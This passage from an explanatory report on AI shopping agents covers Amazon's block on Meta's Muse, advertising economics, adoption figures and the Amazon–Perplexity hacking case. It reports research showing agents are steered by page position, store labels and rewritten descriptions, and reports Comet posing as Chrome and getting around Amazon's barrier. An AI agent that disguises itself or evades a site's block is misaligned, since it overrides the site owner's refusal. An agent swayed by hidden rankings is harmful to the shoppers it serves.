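100 × (0.1 × A) ÷ (0.1 × V) = 100 × A ÷ V

The tenth cancels out. Amazon would need the same payment per order whether agents placed 1% of its orders or 20%.

Walmart reports $150.4 billion of online sales. Amazon's equivalent figure is harder to find because Amazon counts only its fees as revenue when an independent seller makes a sale on its site. The table assumes that Amazon's customers order $800 billion of goods a year.

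| | Amazon | Walmart |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly advertising income | $68.6 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Loss if a tenth of orders move to agents | $6.9 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Yearly value of online orders | $800 billion (assumed) | $150.4 billion |
| Payment needed on a $100 order | $8.58 | $4.26 |

If Amazon's orders were worth $600 billion, the payment would be $11.43, and at $1 trillion it would be $6.86. Walmart's payment may also be too high, since its online sales figure probably leaves out part of the value of goods from independent sellers.

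Amazon's advertising business is more than ten times the size of Walmart's, but on these assumptions Amazon would lose only about twice as much per online order. Walmart's advertising business is small compared with its total sales, but most of those sales are in stores, where Muse can't take over the shopping.

Amazon has much more to lose than Walmart relative to profit. A tenth of Amazon's third-quarter advertising revenue was $1.96 billion, or 19% of the operating income of the two segments that contain its stores. Walmart's loss of $640 million would be about 2% of its yearly operating income, though it would still have eliminated all of that year's growth in operating income.

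The assumption that advertising income falls in proportion is probably too pessimistic for both companies, because Amazon also sells advertising during Prime Video programs and Walmart sells it on Vizio televisions, which people will still watch if Muse does their shopping. A tenth is also a large share of orders. EMARKETER's *Retail's AI reckoning* (2026) estimates that AI-driven shopping will make up roughly 3% of US online sales in 2026 and 15% by 2030.

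However, advertisers could cut their budgets before shoppers leave. Dan Marc, who runs the retail media company Footprints AI, expects bigger discounts on retailers' digital advertising as shoppers turn to AI. He also expects Amazon and Walmart to sign their largest advertisers to multi-year contracts, according to Sunil. If he is right about the discounts, retailers would earn less even from people who never use an agent.

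### When a block pays for itself

Blocking agents to protect advertising income makes sense only if enough of the blocked customers come back and shop for themselves. If a blocked Amazon customer goes to Walmart instead, Amazon loses the whole order.

Suppose a $100 order earns each retailer $5 before advertising, and treat all advertising income as profit. Both simplifications are crude, but they make the tradeoff easy to see. Now take 100 orders that customers want to place through Muse:

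- If Amazon admits Muse, it earns $5 on each order, or $500.
- If Amazon blocks Muse, it earns $13.58 on each order from a customer who returns to its site, and nothing from the rest. It does better with the block if at least 37 of the 100 return.
- If Walmart blocks Muse, it earns only $9.26 on each returning customer's order, so it needs at least 54 to return.

This seems to explain the split better than the size of Amazon's advertising business alone. Both companies would lose advertising income by admitting agents, but Amazon can withstand turning away more customers. It can probably also expect more of them to return, because Prime members have already paid for delivery.

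The same calculation could turn against Amazon if people come to rely on Muse for most of their shopping, because fewer of them would then open Amazon's app themselves when Muse can't. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst at the research firm GlobalData, says Amazon currently believes its own AI tools can meet its customers' needs. He thinks it might change its mind if outside agents began to influence a large share of purchases, according to 虎嗅网.

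### Whether agents respond to advertising

The calculations so far assume that agents ignore advertising completely. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They found that agents are less likely to choose products labeled "Sponsored" but still respond strongly to placement near the top of the page, which is what advertisers are usually paying for.

Researchers built a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, toilet paper and washing machines. An AI agent received a picture of the page and a general instruction to choose a good product for a typical person. It then put one product in the cart.

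For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the products and randomly varying their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They also randomly added labels marking products as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (a recommendation from the store) or low in stock. Because a good product was no more likely than a bad one to get a label, the researchers could measure the effect of the label itself.

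They ran the test on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with between 3,700 and 4,000 choices from each. They then fitted a standard statistical model of choice, the conditional logit. It gives each product a score, U, which adds up the effects of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product's own appeal. The chance that the agent chooses product j is:

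P(j) = exp(U of product j) ÷ the sum of exp(U) over all eight products

The table shows what happens to a product that starts in the bottom row with a 10% chance. Allouah and colleagues published the results for the two labels, and the other two rows follow from their estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
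| Move to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to the top row and add "Sponsored" | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| Add the "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

A detergent brand that paid for a place in the top row would therefore still roughly double its chances of being chosen by Claude or GPT-4.1, despite the sponsored label. It would gain almost nothing with Gemini. The researchers similarly say that sponsored listings draw attention to a product but make it somewhat less credible.

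The best column also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the third and fourth. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom. Advertising positions are therefore hard to price, because their value can change as soon as an AI company updates its model.

The researchers repeated the test without a web page, giving the agents a ranked list of products as data, which is closer to what Walmart's Agent Gateway sends. The agents still favored products near the top, though Gemini preferred third place to first. They also still penalized sponsored products and favored the store's "Overall Pick". Telling an agent to ignore position had little effect on its preference for certain positions. Telling it to put price first made it much more sensitive to price and less influenced by "Overall Pick", but some preference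 for position remained.

These results suggest that retailers could keep selling advertising aimed at agents, at least for a while. They also give retailers a bad incentive, because a paid product does better with an agent if the store moves it up the list and leaves off the ad label, and better still if the store calls it an "Overall Pick". Shoppers would have trouble catching this, because Manic's complaint about hidden rankings applies to paid positions too.

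Brands may also find it cheaper to influence agents by rewriting product descriptions, which would give them less reason to pay Amazon for sponsored listings. In another test, the researchers had an AI system rewrite one product's description to appeal to the shopping agent, without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Most rewrites made no clear difference, but about a quarter produced large gains, including 15.4 points for a toilet paper with Claude.

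The experiment was simpler than real shopping. The agents saw only eight products, couldn't open product pages, and usually weren't shopping for a customer with a budget or a favorite brand. More specific instructions should leave an agent less room for its own habits. The models tested are also old by late 2026 standards, and Muse wasn't among them, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to what Muse would do today.

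The general finding about position has some independent support. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers published Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The buyers strongly favored the first offer they received, even when waiting might have brought a better one.

### What a store learns from browsing

Suppose someone shopping for detergent on Amazon searches for "sensitive skin" and opens three products. They read complaints about the scent of the first, put the second in the cart, then swap it for the third, which costs $2 less. Amazon can record all of this and infer that the customer may have sensitive skin, that the second and third products compete, and that $2 was probably enough to change the decision.

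According to 虎嗅网, Amazon can use this information to improve its recommendations and sell better-targeted advertising. In the example, the maker of the second detergent might pay to appear whenever someone looks at the third. The losses of customer data and advertising income therefore overlap, because much of the data's value to Amazon comes from the advertising it helps sell.

If Muse compares products for the customer, Amazon loses most of the data it would have collected from the customer's own browsing. Even a full record of the pages Muse opened would reveal little about what the customer likes.

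Greg Buzek of IHL Group thinks Amazon is less worried about missing an order than about gradually losing its understanding of its customers. Saunders puts more weight on Amazon's wish to protect its closed system of store, services and advertising. Both are outside analysts inferring Amazon's motives, but Herrera's report on the talks with Meta supports each view, since it mentions advertising and customer relationships.

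Buzek's argument is stronger for products that customers research at length than for those they reorder regularly. Amazon can see from its order history that a customer buys the same detergent every six weeks, and it keeps that history whether a person or an agent places the order. But a customer may buy a laptop only once every five years and spend a week deciding. If they do that research in Muse, Amazon learns very little about why they chose one model over another.

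A retailer with an interface for agents could recover some of the customer's reasons for buying by asking for them with each search, for example that the detergent is for a baby's clothes. The agent's maker could refuse, and the customer might reasonably object.

Walmart and Home Depot have less of this data to lose because they do most of their business in stores. Online sales were about 21% of Walmart's net sales in the year to January 2026, and Home Depot's $25 billion online business is about 15% of its total sales. Walmart will still see what millions of people buy at its checkouts each week, although a receipt doesn't show what else they considered.

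When Muse does the shopping, Meta gets the customer data the retailer loses. It also gets a record that no single retailer has of how the same customer compared Amazon, Walmart and Home Depot. Meta could use that record to sell advertising. A detergent brand might then move its advertising budget from Amazon to Meta, which would hurt Amazon more than an agent that ignored advertising, because a competitor would get the money.

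### Agent fees

Zuckerberg said on October 21 that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026). He expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, 2026). He wants to start earning money from Muse sooner, through these fees and subscriptions (Sunny K S, *Meta's Muse AI*).

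Meta doesn't appear to have announced a fee rate. At 2%, a customer would have to spend $12,000 a year through Muse to earn Meta as much in fees as a $20-a-month subscription. Fees would matter more for the many people who use Muse for free.

When Muse shops on an ordinary website as a browser agent, the store has not agreed to pay Meta anything, so Meta would find it hard to collect a fee. Meta therefore has a financial reason to prefer arrangements like the Agent Gateway and to keep talking to Amazon.

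In *The Agent Advantage*, a report by PYMNTS's research arm, 80% of merchants said they expected to pay a fee or commission on sales through agents. The figure doesn't show whether they are happy to pay or how much they would accept. Many merchants are used to the idea because they already pay Amazon a commission on each sale and often buy advertising there as well.

A separate PYMNTS report found that only 15% of merchants had product data ready for agents to read. Many merchants who expect to pay for agent sales therefore can't yet give agents reliable information about their products.

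OpenAI charged merchants a small fee on purchases completed through Instant Checkout, a feature Walmart tried and then replaced. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. This assurance matters because an agent's maker could earn more by sending customers to the stores that pay the most. Even if Meta charged a single rate, it would have a reason to favor stores that pay over those that don't.

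Fees are particularly hard for Amazon to negotiate with Meta, because each company could expect the other to pay. In the earlier example, Amazon would need $8.58 on a $100 order to replace its lost advertising. If Meta wanted $2 on the same order, they would start $10.58 apart. Meta could narrow that gap by letting Amazon show sponsored products in Muse, but Muse's users would then see ads that an agent might have spared them.

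Walmart earns about $4.20 in operating income on every $100 of sales, so a 2% fee to an outside AI agent would take almost half the average profit on an order. Walmart might accept that to gain a new customer, but it would be a bad deal for the company if the shopper would have bought from Walmart anyway.

A $2 fee would also make a block more attractive to both retailers. Each would earn $3 on an order from Muse, so for a block to be worthwhile, Amazon would need only 23 of every 100 blocked customers to return, and Walmart would need 33. Neither Walmart nor Meta appears to have said whether Walmart pays for the orders Muse places through the Gateway.

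## Whether shoppers are moving to outside agents

How much Amazon loses by blocking outside agents depends on how many customers want to shop through them. Jassy told investors in October 2026 that few customers buy this way. He called the experience "still not great" and no easier than going straight to a retailer, Herrera reports. Zuckerberg has called shopping the top use of Muse, which more than 10 million people had set up by then.

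Both can be right, because Zuckerberg was ranking the things people do with Muse, while Jassy was comparing outside agents with every other way of shopping. Shopping could be the most common request in an app with 10 million users and still produce a tiny share of online orders, especially if many of those requests are only price comparisons.

Figures on "AI shopping" also mix different kinds of behavior. A person may ask a chatbot for gift ideas, click a chatbot's link to a store, approve an order that an agent has prepared, or let an agent buy without asking. The first two are much more common than the last two, but they are of little use in estimating how many orders Amazon loses by keeping Muse out.

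### Asking AI for ideas

About half of US holiday shoppers (49%) planned to use AI for their shopping in 2026, according to a November survey by the National Retail Federation, the retailers' trade association. *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* (Zeller, 2026) breaks the figure down by age: 68% of Generation Z, 63% of millennials, 47% of Generation X and 23% of baby boomers. Around two in five of the Gen Z and millennial users described AI as a "holiday shopping assistant" they used at every step. That could still mean asking ChatGPT about each gift and then buying it in the usual way.

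A survey by the company Impact found a higher figure, 69% of US consumers, according to EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026). Finding deals, comparing prices and summarizing promotions tied as the most popular uses. The two surveys covered different groups at different times, and people may be more likely to say yes if given a list of small tasks.

AI is a common source of shopping advice, according to surveys of what people have already done, which are more reliable than surveys of their plans. PYMNTS found that 47% of online shoppers had used AI during their latest purchase, and that ChatGPT's share as a product research tool rose from 2% to 30% in two years. Manic (2026), in *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday*, reports that over half of shoppers used AI to choose products that day.

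Far fewer people want AI to make the decision. 虎嗅网 reports that in a 2026 Gartner survey of US consumers, 11% would let AI decide which low-risk everyday goods to buy, while 31% would let it narrow the choices. For electronics, 28% would let AI compare products. 虎嗅网 doesn't give the sample size or question wording, so the gap between 11% and 31% is more useful than either number alone. James (2026), in *Holiday shoppers only want a dash of AI for the gift hunt*, also describes shoppers who want help comparing prices and narrowing down ideas, but not with the purchase itself.

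Somewhat more people trust AI to handle the payment, though the share is still low. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle their transactions.

Another Gartner survey suggests a likely reason. Among people who had recently used AI shopping tools, 54% said they had to recheck everything the AI told them, and 62% felt that its information had wasted their time. As Jassy argued, an agent is not much more convenient than the store's own website if its user has to recheck the price, model and delivery date.

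### Clicking through to a store

On Cyber Monday 2026, visits to US retail sites from AI services were up 91% on the year before, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe counts people who click a link in an AI service, so this measures referrals, not the use of agents.

Adobe also reports growth of 1,373% over two years. Together, the two figures mean that these visits grew about 7.7-fold in 2025 and 1.9-fold in 2026. The growth rate fell sharply, but visits rose by a similar number each year because 2026 started from a much larger base.

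On Cyber Monday, these visitors were 72% more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17% a year earlier, and brought in 103% more revenue per visit. In September, they were 90% more likely to buy and brought in 83% more revenue per visit, according to *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026), which also uses Adobe's data. AI didn't necessarily cause all those extra sales. It may help people find products they want, but someone who has already compared five televisions in ChatGPT is also closer to buying than someone who taps an advertisement on social media.

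Adobe's announcement doesn't give AI's share of all visits. The consulting firm Bain, using data from the web analytics company Similarweb, put it below 1% in November, according to Wahba. If AI services supplied 1% of visits and each was worth about twice as much as other visits, they would account for about 2% of online revenue, or roughly $300 million on Cyber Monday. This upper estimate is rough because it combines two companies' data. It also leaves out people who get advice from a chatbot and then type in the store's address.

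A shopper who clicks through to a store still sees its pages and sponsored products, so the retailer keeps its advertising income and most of its customer data. These visits are a reason for Amazon to reconsider asking ChatGPT's bots to stay away, since ChatGPT may send fewer people to a store whose pages it can't read, but they are a much weaker reason to admit Muse.

### Orders that agents placed

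Stripe, whose Link wallet Muse can use to pay, recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), which cites The New York Times. Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same weekend in 2025, so agents' share was about 0.05%, and probably a little less if Stripe's total grew the next year.

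Yang reports in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe has a leading position in how agents pay, so its data is a good place to look. The data leaves out some orders, possibly including what Muse buys through the Agent Gateway, because Walmart charges the card saved in the customer's account. But even if agents spent ten times as much as Stripe recorded, their share would be only about 0.5% on this comparison.

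Manic counted orders and found a similar result. Agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday, or 0.016%. Their orders tend to be larger than other orders, which would bring their share of spending closer to Stripe's figure.

Reports of enormous growth are compatible with these tiny shares. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), by the fraud-prevention company Forter, reports that orders from agents at the merchants it serves were 197 times as high over the holiday weekend as in the 2025 peak season. Forter counts only orders that an agent placed itself, and there were probably very few of those in 2025. If agents had placed 100 orders then, a 197-fold increase would mean only 19,700 now. Forter doesn't publish the number of these orders or agents' share of all orders.

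Its breakdown by agent is more informative:

| Agent | Share of agent orders, November 23–29 | Average order, September–November | How it checks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 53% | $229 | Store's own pages |
| Grok | 19% | $283 | Store's own pages |
| ChatGPT | 18% | $238 | Interface for agents |
| Instinct | 6% | $230 | Store's own pages |
| ChatGPT Agent | 2% | $235 | Store's own pages |
| Google | 2% | $116 | Interface for agents |

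Muse placed more than half of these orders less than three months after its launch, which supports Zuckerberg's claim that people shop with it. Agents also shifted toward using stores' ordinary pages. The share of agent orders placed that way rose from 15% in the week of September 7, two weeks before Forter first detected Muse, to 80% in the week of November 23. Most agent shopping at Forter's merchants therefore doesn't depend on an interface like Walmart's.

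So far, the order sizes don't fit Walmart's hope that agents will take over routine shopping. The average agent order for physical goods was $249, and only 26% of all agent orders were under $50. A large grocery order could easily cost $150, but few people can be using an agent just to replace a bottle of detergent.

Other companies' figures are harder to interpret. Shopify says its sales through AI agents were 3.3 times those of the previous Black Friday, but it gave no dollar amount (Ehsan, 2026, *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More*). The gap between 3.3 and 197 suggests Shopify counts a wider range of sales than Forter does. commercetools, which makes software for online stores, reported that traffic from shopping agents quadrupled in a month (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI shopping traffic quadruples in commercetools Black Week*). An agent might visit ten stores before buying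 from one, so traffic can grow much faster than orders.

*AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday* (Faisal, 2026) reports, from Stripe's daily figures, that spending through agents was 95% higher on Black Friday than on the previous Friday, and that 49% more people used them. A third of the Black Friday users were new, and their number was about equal to the whole increase in users. Ordinary shoppers also spend far more on Black Friday than a week earlier, and it will be a few quieter months before it is clear whether the new users stay. Ernie Tedeschi, Stripe's head of economic research, said agent shoppers "seem to be coming back".

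### Approving the order or leaving it to the agent

None of these counts separates orders that a customer approved from orders that an agent placed alone. Most orders were probably approved, since Muse is meant to ask before a purchase and Walmart requires approval by default. The 11% in Gartner's survey therefore can't be compared directly with Stripe's 0.05%, because the survey measures willingness to let AI decide, while Stripe's figure includes orders where the customer made the final decision.

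Many more people say they would let AI decide than seem to use an agent for even a small part of their shopping, so reluctance to give up control doesn't explain why agents' share is so small. Agents are new and make a lot of mistakes, and many stores don't work well with them.

Visa measured those mistakes in autumn 2026. It told 22 personal AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, and each agent made 15 shopping trips. Wahba reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Visa earns money when people pay by card, so it had no obvious reason to make agents look bad. The test is weaker evidence about reordering a familiar detergent, which requires much less judgment.

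This supports Jassy's "still not great" fairly well. Other retailers, including some that want agents' business, also support his claim about numbers. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agentic shopping accounted for only a small amount of sales, though Target already sells through ChatGPT. Michael Bender of the department store chain Kohl's also called agentic shopping small, but said it brought in shoppers who spent more than average.

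Amazon was blocking the most widely used agent when Jassy said that few customers bought through agents, so low use at Amazon can't show how many people would use Muse there if they could. The Stripe and Forter figures are better evidence because they come from stores where agents could complete orders.

### Morgan Stanley's forecast

In a 2025 report, Morgan Stanley forecast that agentic shopping could account for $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending by 2030, or 10% to 20% of the market, according to Herrera. Both ends of the range imply a total market of about $1.9 trillion, so they differ mainly in the share that agents would handle.

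Agents would reach a 10% share if, for example, 40% of online shoppers used them for a quarter of their spending, and a 20% share if half of online shoppers used them for 40% of their spending. These combinations are illustrations, not Morgan Stanley's assumptions, but they show that the forecast depends on a large part of the population using agents habitually.

Stripe's $20 million over four days is $5 million a day, or about $1.8 billion a year if every day were that busy. Reaching $190 billion by 2030 would take a 104-fold increase, or more than tripling every year for four years. Reaching $385 billion would take growth of about 3.8-fold a year. If Stripe's figure covered only a quarter of agents' spending, reaching $190 billion would still take growth of about 2.3-fold a year.

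AI's share of online sales is much closer to Morgan Stanley's range if "agentic" includes purchases that people complete themselves after AI has helped them choose. EMARKETER estimates that AI-driven shopping makes up roughly 3% of US online sales in 2026. That is about 60 times agents' share of Stripe's payments, so the estimate must include much more than orders placed by agents. Under that broader definition, AI's share would need to rise only three- to sevenfold to reach Morgan Stanley's range.

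Holiday sales can't show whether the forecast is right, because Muse was less than three months old. Brian Stempeck, whose startup Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the growth of agent shopping "definitely disappointing", but Tedeschi said Stripe was happy with that growth. For a retailer deciding whether to block agents now, the forecast is a reason to watch them closely, but not to assume that a tenth of its orders will soon depend on them.

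### Whether blocked customers went elsewhere

There is no direct evidence that Amazon's block made shoppers switch retailers. The holiday figures don't track whether people who saw Amazon's notice in Muse then opened Amazon's app, bought from Walmart or gave up. Amazon's share of US consumer retail spending rose from 8.6% to 9.3% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while Walmart's stayed at 7.8%, according to PYMNTS. Those shares predate Muse, so they show only that Amazon was in a strong position when it imposed the block.

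Amazon could check how often customers whose agents it turned away bought the same product within a day or two, and Meta could count how often Muse placed the order at another store after Amazon turned it away. Neither company has published such figures.

We can still estimate how much the answer matters. The table compares blocking outside agents with admitting agents that ignore all advertising. It assumes, as before, that Amazon's customers order $800 billion of goods a year, and that on a $100 order Amazon earns $5 before advertising, plus $8.58 from advertising if the customer shops in person.

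| Share of orders customers want to place through outside agents | Cost of the block if none of them return | Gain from the block if all of them return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $20 million | $34 million |
| 1% | $400 million | $690 million |
| 10% | $4 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 20% | $8 billion | $13.7 billion |

Even the worst result in the table would be too small for Amazon's investors to notice at today's share, but at Morgan Stanley's 10%, misjudging customers' loyalty could cost billions of dollars a year. The true cost could be higher at any share, because a customer who starts using Muse at Walmart might move other shopping there too.

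### What this means for retailers

Walmart shouldn't expect much extra revenue from being early, at least in its first year. But it can learn which searches agents handle badly and how often customers return what agents buy, and fix the Gateway before many people depend on it.

Walmart's products may be well suited to shopping through outside AI agents. Luca Cian, a business professor at the University of Virginia, found that people trust AI recommendations more for practical goods, such as food and cleaning products, than for clothes and other matters of taste, 虎嗅网 reports. But PYMNTS warns that Walmart could end up only fulfilling orders while an AI company controls how people find products. That risk grows as the Gateway becomes more successful.

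Amazon can keep blocking outside agents for now with little risk. It can count the agents it turns away, so it should notice rising demand before outsiders do, and it can lift the block at any time. Its own assistant is also far ahead. The consulting firm Kearney credits it with $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, Wahba reports.

Waiting could also weaken Amazon's position in its talks with Meta. Meta currently needs Amazon's products for Muse more than Amazon needs Muse's orders, which should help Amazon get good terms on advertising and search results. That advantage will shrink if Muse keeps growing and its users get used to buying elsewhere, so Amazon may do better to make a deal while agents are still unimportant to its sales.

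Home Depot has less reason to hurry than Walmart. Visa's test suggests that agents are worst at the kind of question Home Depot's customers often have, such as whether one product works with another. A simple rule that agents identify themselves lets the company observe how they perform without building much to support them.

A small online shop faces a different choice because it usually has no advertising income to protect. At the same $5 profit per order, it earns $500 from 100 agent orders if it lets agents in. If it blocks them and 80 of the customers come back, it earns $400. Blocking can't increase its profit unless agents bring other costs, such as fees, fraud or more returns. An agent might also find a shop its customer had never heard of, whereas most people already know Amazon.

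Letting agents in can also cost very little. Most agent orders at Forter's merchants go through stores' ordinary pages, so a small shop may only need to make sure its bot defenses don't block them. Forter recommends this, though it also sells the fraud checks that such a shop would then need. According to 虎嗅网, Boston Consulting Group found that 42% of retailers and brands planned to let any qualifying outside agent see their products, 32% would accept only chosen ones, and 6% would block agents altogether.

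Fees could make blocking an agent worthwhile. If the agent's maker charged $2 on a $100 order, the small shop would keep $3, and it would earn more by blocking the agent if more than 60 of every 100 customers came back on their own. A well-known brand might get that many back, but a shop that people discovered through the agent almost certainly wouldn't.

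## Whether a retailer may refuse a customer's agent, and who answers for a wrong order

A US retailer can usually block a customer's agent, because no federal law requires a store to serve software. Amazon also sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025, arguing that shopping in Amazon's store with Perplexity's Comet was a form of computer hacking. Amazon won a temporary order in March 2026 but lost it on appeal in August. The case then returned to the trial court, where Amazon began to rely more on contract law.

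### Amazon's complaint about Comet

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), the letter Amazon's lawyer sent on October 31, says that Perplexity had a feature called "Buy with Pro" in November 2024, a year before the lawsuit. The feature placed customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity ran itself. Customers could have trouble returning a product because the order was in Perplexity's account. According to the letter, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies had agreed on terms.

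In early August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet shopping in customers' accounts. Kaba writes that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome, and that Perplexity refused Amazon's request to identify it. Amazon then put up a barrier, which Perplexity got around within a day. Amazon's executives complained again in September. The letter gave Perplexity until 5 p.m. on November 3 to comply.

Perplexity called the demand bullying, and Amazon sued. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025).

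Amazon relied on two anti-hacking laws. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or goes beyond the access they have, and obtains information from it. It is mainly a criminal law, but a company can sue under it over losses of at least $5,000. Amazon cited the cost of tracing Comet and building barriers against it as its losses. California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) is broader because it also covers a person who causes the access.

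### An injunction that never took effect

On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. She thought the question was close but that Amazon would probably win, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Ballard Spahr (2026) reports that she ruled this way because Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization, which the customer's permission did not replace.

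The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's store and from creating accounts for them. Perplexity also had to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Chesney delayed the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold on March 16, a day before it would have taken effect (ruling quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026).

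### Whose permission counts

Perplexity's best argument is that Amazon has already given the customer access, through an account and an invitation to search, compare and order. Customers already use software such as password managers, browsers that fill in addresses, and screen readers for blind people. Nobody thinks the maker of a screen reader has broken into Amazon's computers. Comet does more than these tools, but it does what the customer asked, on the customer's own machine. If every such tool needed Amazon's consent, Amazon could make it a federal crime to use a browser it disliked.

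Several civil liberties and technology groups supported Perplexity. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute, opposed using anti-hacking law against tools that users direct. The EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla joined, argued more narrowly that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon.

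Amazon responded that customers can't give permission they don't have. It lets customers use its store on conditions that exclude hidden agents, and it had told Perplexity directly to stay out. Amazon also rejected the comparison of Comet to a passive tool, because Perplexity's servers direct what Comet does inside the customer's account. It called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

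At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the customer might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, Stockopedia reports. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" for AI and asked whether an agent ever has intent.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The best precedent for Amazon is *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a website that brought a person's social networks together. Facebook users let Power into their accounts, and Power sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop, then blocked its network address. Power switched to other addresses and carried on.

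The court thought the users' consent might have been enough at first, but after the letter, Power was acting without authorization, whatever its users wanted. The court compared Power to someone who has the key to a friend's safe deposit box. That person also needs the bank's permission to enter, and the bank can withdraw it if they arrive with a shotgun.

This ruling applies directly to password-protected accounts, and the facts look much like Amazon's. In both cases, the company refused access in writing and put up a technical barrier, which the other side got around. But the court also said that breaking a website's terms of use alone does not violate the CFAA, so Amazon needed its warnings to Perplexity as well as its conditions of use.

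### Van Buren and hiQ

Perplexity could draw on two later cases that read the CFAA more narrowly. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to look up plates and the CFAA didn't cover his improper reason for doing so. The Court described the test as whether the gates to that part of the computer are up or down.

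Van Buren v. United States doesn't settle whether it is hacking for a customer to open their own order history with an agent the retailer doesn't want. It is hard to see why it should be, since the customer can open that history themselves. But Van Buren used his own valid login, and the Court didn't consider a company that uses somebody else's login after the computer's owner has refused. It also left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized, or only a technical barrier can.

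The other case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), concerned a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit concluded that the CFAA probably doesn't apply to pages that anyone can open without a password, since nobody needs authorization to see them. The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because the data in that case was behind a password.

An agent that checks the price of detergent without signing in is therefore fairly safe from a CFAA claim in the western states. *hiQ* offers much less protection to an agent that signs in to buy it. Even for public pages, the ruling protects only against hacking claims. The trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

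### The Ninth Circuit's decision

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It avoided the contest between the customer's permission and Amazon's refusal by finding that Perplexity had probably never accessed Amazon's computers. The judges relied on how Comet works:

1. The customer asks Comet's assistant to find a product, and the browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon.
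2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers work out what to do next and send back an instruction.
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the customer's browser, which contacts Amazon again.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The customer is the person using the assistant, which the court held is a tool.

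The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. They worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for using an agent. Judge Milan Smith wrote in the opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

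Ropes & Gray explains that *Power Ventures* didn't control the result because the earlier court had focused on authorization and assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers. The judges saw the case as closer to a 2022 trial court ruling about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. Comet is more active than that extension, but BrandTotal's servers didn't contact Facebook's either.

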